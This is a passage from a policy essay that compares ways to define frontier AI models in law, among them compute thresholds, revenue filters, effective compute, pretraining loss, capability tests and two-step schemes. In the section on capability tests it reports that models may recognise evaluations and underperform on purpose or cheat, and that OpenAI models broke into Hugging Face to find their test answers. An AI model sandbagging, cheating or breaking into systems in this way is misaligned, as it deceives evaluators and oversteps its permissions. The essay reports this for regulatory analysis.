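$$C > 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP} \quad\text{and}\quad (R > \$500\ \text{million}\ \ \text{or}\ \ S > \$1\ \text{billion})$$

C is the training compute of the developer's models, R is its yearly revenue from AI, and S is its yearly spending on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the test covers only a few developers.

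In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To determine which developers it covers, the bill presumably uses the June framework's test or something close to it. A spokesperson said that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, calling the bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The bill's best-known numbers, $1 billion in damage and 50 deaths or serious injuries, concern when the government could have a model blocked, not which developers are covered, as *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*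 (Stanciuc, 2026) explains. The rewrite that Anthropic has since promised concerns how far the bill would override state laws.

The day after the leak, David Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use about 100 times as many operations as the 10^25 threshold, and that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

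The table applies three tests to four invented developers.

| Developer | 10^25 line alone | Anthropic's June test | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $30 million AI revenue, $150 million research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Growing company: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million AI revenue, $400 million research spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory without a product: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $900 million research spending | Covered | Not covered | Covered, with lighter duties |
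| Small firm: 3 × 10^24 FLOP, no revenue, $20 million research spending | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Sacks's objection is a good one against a threshold of 10^25 operations alone. If a start-up trains with 10^24 operations today and its runs grow 4.5-fold a year, it will cross that threshold in about 18 months. The objection mostly fails against the June test, because a company with half a billion dollars in AI revenue, or a billion-dollar research budget, is not a start-up in any ordinary sense. The word "eventually" still has some force, because as compute grows, the first half of the test will exclude fewer and fewer companies, and coverage will depend almost entirely on the dollar amounts. If most large software companies come to train their own models and sell AI products, the test will cover many of them.

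The 100-fold gap is also doubtful, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 exceed a line at 10^25 by less than a factor of ten.

The third row of the table is a more serious problem for Anthropic. SB 53 gives smaller companies lighter duties, whereas the June test exempts them entirely. A laboratory that spends $900 million a year could pay for about six runs of 10^26 operations and still fall outside the test. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. If the draft also contains the June test, this laboratory would lose its current duties in California and have none anywhere in the United States once the bill passed.

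A lower threshold with a size filter does well on the first two of California's tests. It does slightly better than the present rule on the fourth, because a developer has to be ten times more efficient to avoid coverage. But it still counts operations, so it can leave out a strong sparse model and cover a weaker dense one. The June framework acknowledges part of this problem, saying that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

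### Revenue or research spending alone

A law could also use the company's size instead of a compute count to decide who is covered. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for placing duties on the company that develops frontier AI instead of on each model. They suggested the company's spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Much of what worries regulators is the company's conduct, such as how well it protects its models from theft and what it does with them before release.

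Definitions based on a developer's revenue or budget do best on the fourth test. When a developer replaces a dense model with a sparse one, or pretraining with reinforcement learning, its revenue stays the same and its budget changes little. It also doesn't matter whether Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 count as one model or two.

A company also knows its size in advance, at least if the law refers to the previous calendar year, as SB 53 does. Total revenue is a simple measure because it appears in any company's accounts. "AI-derived revenue" doesn't, so an advertising company that uses a language model to rank its adverts would have to decide how much of its income comes from the model. The narrower term does exclude companies like Airbnb, whose large revenue comes from something else. Research spending can also be hard to separate from other spending, because the same chips may train models one month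 and serve customers the next. Outsiders can check a listed company's audited accounts, but usually only a regulator with the power to demand a private company's accounts can see them.

Ball's earlier criticism that compute thresholds give companies a second reason to cut a cost also applies to thresholds based on research spending. A revenue threshold is much harder to avoid, since hardly any company would turn away customers to get out of writing a safety report.

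A small firm with a dangerous model is the difficult case for revenue and spending thresholds. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. A firm with $20 million and good researchers could attempt something similar and be below every such threshold proposed so far. One House discussion draft sets its thresholds lower than most, but it would still miss a firm that has trained a frontier model and not yet sold anything. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes the draft's two tiers, one for developers of frontier models with more than $50 million in yearly revenue and a second for those above $500 million.

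Algorithmic progress makes this case more likely. A run of 10^26 operations now costs about $140 million. If the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, achieving that ability would cost $23 million after one year and $4 million after two. The decline will probably be slower for a small firm, and the final run is only part of a research budget. Even so, a small firm could stay well below a $1 billion spending threshold. Developer-based triggers avoid disputes over how to count compute, but they still depend on dangerous models being expensive.

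A defender could reply that a small firm will rarely be the first to develop a given ability. By the time it can afford to do so, larger companies will have had that ability for a year or two, and governments will have had time to study it. This argument is reasonable for general ability but weaker for a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, which may have no larger predecessor.

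### Effective compute

Another approach keeps the compute count and corrects it for efficiency:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = m \times C$$

C is the physical count of operations, and m is an efficiency multiplier. To calculate m, divide the number of operations that a reference method would need for the same result by the number that the developer's method needs. If m is 3, the reference method would need three times as many operations.

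Suppose a law takes the methods of September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53, as its reference and sets the line at 10^26 effective operations. A developer finishes a run of 2 × 10^25 operations in December 2026. If efficiency doubles every nine months, m has reached about 3.0:

$$3.0 \times (2 \times 10^{25}) = 6.0 \times 10^{25}$$

The model is below the line. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, m is about 8.4:

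$$8.4 \times (2 \times 10^{25}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{26}$$

The model is now above the threshold. Both rates come from published research, and the legal status of every model between roughly 1.2 and 3.4 × 10^25 operations would depend on which rate the legislature chose.

These are also averages over the whole field. A developer's true multiplier might be anywhere from 1 with poor methods to 20 with excellent ones. A law that gave everyone the average would lower the physical threshold for all developers without correcting for any developer's choices. A legislature that wants this can do it more openly with a timetable. If a threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2027 fell sixfold each year, it would be 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 in January 2029. Developers could read the dates in the statute, so the timetable passes the first two tests easily. However, unless the law applied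 the threshold in force when training began, by 2029 it would cover DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model that took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and would by then be well behind the frontier.

An accurate correction needs a separate multiplier for each model, and that multiplier depends on what the regulator measures. OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so by that measure its small amount of extra training had a multiplier of about 1. But o1 also scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, which is a little more than a year of progress at the frontier. If a year of progress means a sixfold gain in efficiency, the higher score corresponds to about seven times as much effective compute. If the largest training runs also grew 4.5-fold a year, it corresponds to about 38 times as much. These figures are crude, but better estimates would not eliminate the gap between 1 and 38, because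 the extra training improved some abilities greatly and others hardly at all.

A regulator could calculate the multiplier from a separate factor for each method, such as 7 for a mixture of experts and 2.5 for distillation. A model that used both would get a multiplier of 17.5, but nobody has shown that the two savings multiply in this way near the thresholds, and both vary with the size of the training run. The developer would also have to reveal its methods, which are among its most valuable secrets, and would have an incentive to describe them as ordinary.

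Effective compute is useful inside a company, where researchers know their own methods and can run old and new ones side by side. As a legal definition, it meets the fourth test in principle but does poorly on the other three.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A regulator could avoid estimating efficiency by measuring its result. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed something similar on 22 November 2026, when he published the company's loss curve. As Kaplan restates the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits on progress, based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. These limits would be voluntary, but a law could use the same measurements to define a frontier model.

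Pachocki expresses loss as perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

For pretraining, a measure based on loss passes the fourth test, which compute fails. A sparse model and a dense one with the same loss get the same result, regardless of how much compute each took to train. The same is true of a distilled model and one trained without a teacher. Developers can also predict loss fairly well before a training run by extrapolating from smaller runs.

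The first of Kaplan's three objections is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This objection rules out loss as the only measure, but Pachocki doesn't suggest using it alone.

The second objection is that developers can raise the loss without weakening the model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, mentions changing the training set-up and the evaluation format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer trains an otherwise excellent model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its loss and perplexity would be infinite.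 Any auditor would notice that, but subtler changes are harder to judge because a company may have a good reason to train for something other than predicting the next token, or to divide text into tokens differently.

Loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and measuring loss per character partly corrects for this. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-character text into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another divides it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well, although the second model's loss per token is 25% higher. Their loss per character is the same, at 0.2.

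Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where models may be more likely to develop aims their developers didn't intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

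That third objection is much weaker against a definition than against a limit. A company that only has to file reports after crossing a threshold will usually cross it, whereas a ban would force it to put its effort elsewhere. The objection about gaming is stronger against a definition, because if raising the measured loss has no downside, even a small saving in paperwork is reason enough to do it.

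Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but prefer others. They list four difficulties that Pachocki had already acknowledged: laboratories' loss figures are hard to compare, loss is detached from the evaluations that would prompt action, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. They think the first is easy to solve, since a third party could build one test set for all companies. They are more worried that current pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies under a limit would accumulate better methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or one company broke it.

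Outsiders cannot verify a closed model's loss figure unless the company gives them access to the pretrained model or its token probabilities. Pachocki's post doesn't say who would verify it.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

Since lawmakers care about what a model can do, the obvious alternative is to test for it. A law could define a frontier model as one that scores above a set threshold on tests of, for example, the four risks in Anthropic's framework: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and automated research. In principle, this definition would work however a model was trained, because it would include a sparse model that was cheap to train but can design a pathogen, and exclude an expensive model that performs poorly.

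The first difficulty is timing, because no one can test a model until it is at least partly trained. A company may use a strong model internally for weeks before anyone finishes testing it. Testing partly trained versions helps, though it can't show what later reinforcement learning will add.

Forecasts of model capabilities might give earlier warning. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting how well models will perform as agents. Some predict a benchmark score directly from an input such as compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating from human comparisons, and use that to predict the benchmark score. A legal test that used compute-based forecasts would bring back all the problems of counting compute that it was meant to solve. Forecasts based on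 release date describe the field as a whole, so they can't be used to distinguish good developers from bad ones.

The second difficulty is that a model may be able to do much more than the tester gets it to do. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a larger token budget raised the length of task that the best models could complete from about 2 hours to 14. A threshold of 8 hours would therefore cover those models or not depending on the token budget the tester chose. The law would have to fix the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and then revise them regularly.

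Incentives make this worse. Developers normally work hard for high scores, but if a high score brings legal duties, they have reason to test with a small budget and a clumsy prompt, or to train the model to do badly on the known questions. To uncover hidden ability, Larsen and colleagues suggest letting auditors train the model briefly to see whether the ability comes back. That should work against crude concealment, but it requires deep access to the model.

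Models can also recognise when they are being tested. This matters most for tests of behaviour, since a model that knows it is being watched may act more carefully than usual. In tests of ability, a model can score too low by deliberately doing worse, or too high by cheating. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were looking for the answers to their own test. For a legal trigger, a score that is too low because the model held back is the more dangerous error, and it can't be detected from the score alone.

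A relative trigger removes the need to choose an absolute threshold. The Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework in August 2026 but has not published it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes it as covering general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means the summer of 2026, the threshold is fixed and more models will meet it every month. If it moves with the frontier, the framework will always cover only a handful of leading models.

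If the definition moves as the leading models improve, a model can stop counting as a frontier model without changing. An open-weight model that could help someone build a weapon would no longer be covered once competitors were far enough ahead, although anyone could still download it. A developer also can't know in advance whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what other companies release.

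A public index could at least let others check the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about 7 points wide, or half a year of progress at the current 14 points a year, so it would be unclear whether many models near a cut-off were above or below it. The best score also rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. A rule that covers every model within 14 points of the leader would now include models that match the best from one year ago, compared with nearly two years ago at the earlier pace.

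Fine-tuning adds a practical problem. Each modified model could need its own test, and there are far too many for that.

### A low compute line followed by tests

Training compute can be known early but is a weak indicator of a model's ability, while tests indicate ability better but come later. Several proposals therefore use both. In the simplest version, a developer whose training run exceeds a fairly low compute threshold must notify the government and have the finished model tested. The full set of duties applies only if the model scores high enough on the tests.

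A two-step law changes the argument about where the first line should be, because lowering that line brings more tests, most of which lead to no further duties. In a law like SB 53, lowering the line puts the full duties on everyone above it. Under a two-step law, Sacks's start-up would have to pay for an evaluation but wouldn't need a safety framework or a risk report every six months.

The cost of evaluation limits how low the line can go. Running AISI's short cybersecurity tasks costs at most about $90,000 in tokens. If each of Anthropic's four risk areas cost the same, the total would be $360,000 before staff costs. That is less than 3% of the $14 million cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, but about a quarter of the cost of a run of 10^24. A line at 10^24 would probably need public money for the tests, but it would include DeepSeek-V3 and both V4 models and stay useful longer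 as methods improve. A specialised biological model could still fall below it, and so could another company's modification of an existing model if only the new training counted.

Evaluators have much more power in this two-step design, because one that finds a model unremarkable frees its client from the rest of the statute. Hashim notes that evaluators under the draft bill could certify themselves, and quotes a warning by Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The temptation to be lenient would be stronger in a two-step law. Under a better approach in Anthropic's June framework, agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to developers.

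Somebody also has to choose the tests and change them as models become too capable for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a framework OpenAI published in June omits this. The framework specifies how federal law would override state law far more fully than it does measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would carry out assessments. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. A two-step definition would not work under such a bill, because only Congress could update the second step.

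For the second step, Kaplan would track pretraining loss, a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure describes a company more than a model, so it could cover a developer whose individual models all look modest.

Outsiders could check both steps more easily if they had people inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation and says the company has already begun working with some. Such evaluators have access similar to an employee's. If that includes training records, they could confirm a compute count that nobody outside could reconstruct, and see whether the developer's own tests were serious.

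| Definition | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it survive the training choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, as now | Yes | Yes, apart from gaps in the counting rules | Roughly for open-weight models; hardly for closed ones | No |
| 10^25 FLOP with Anthropic's size filter | Yes | Mostly; "AI-derived revenue" needs a definition | Same for compute; accounts help with size | Slightly better, because the line is lower |
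| Revenue or research spending alone | Yes, from the previous year's accounts | Yes for total revenue; less so for research spending | Yes for listed companies | Yes, but misses small firms |
| Effective compute | Only if the law fixes the multiplier | No | No | In principle; in practice the multiplier is too uncertain |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, by extrapolation | Fairly, once there is a common test text | Only with access to the pretrained model | Yes for pretraining; no for reinforcement learning and inference |
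| Fixed mark on capability tests | No | No; budget, tools and attempts all matter | Yes, with access and enough money | Mostly, if testers repeat the tests after changes |
| Performance relative to the best models | No; depends on competitors | Fairly, with a public index | Yes for released models, within a wide margin | Mostly, but old models drop out |
| Low compute line, then tests | First step yes, second no | Less than compute alone | Better with evaluators inside the company | Yes above the first line; no below it |
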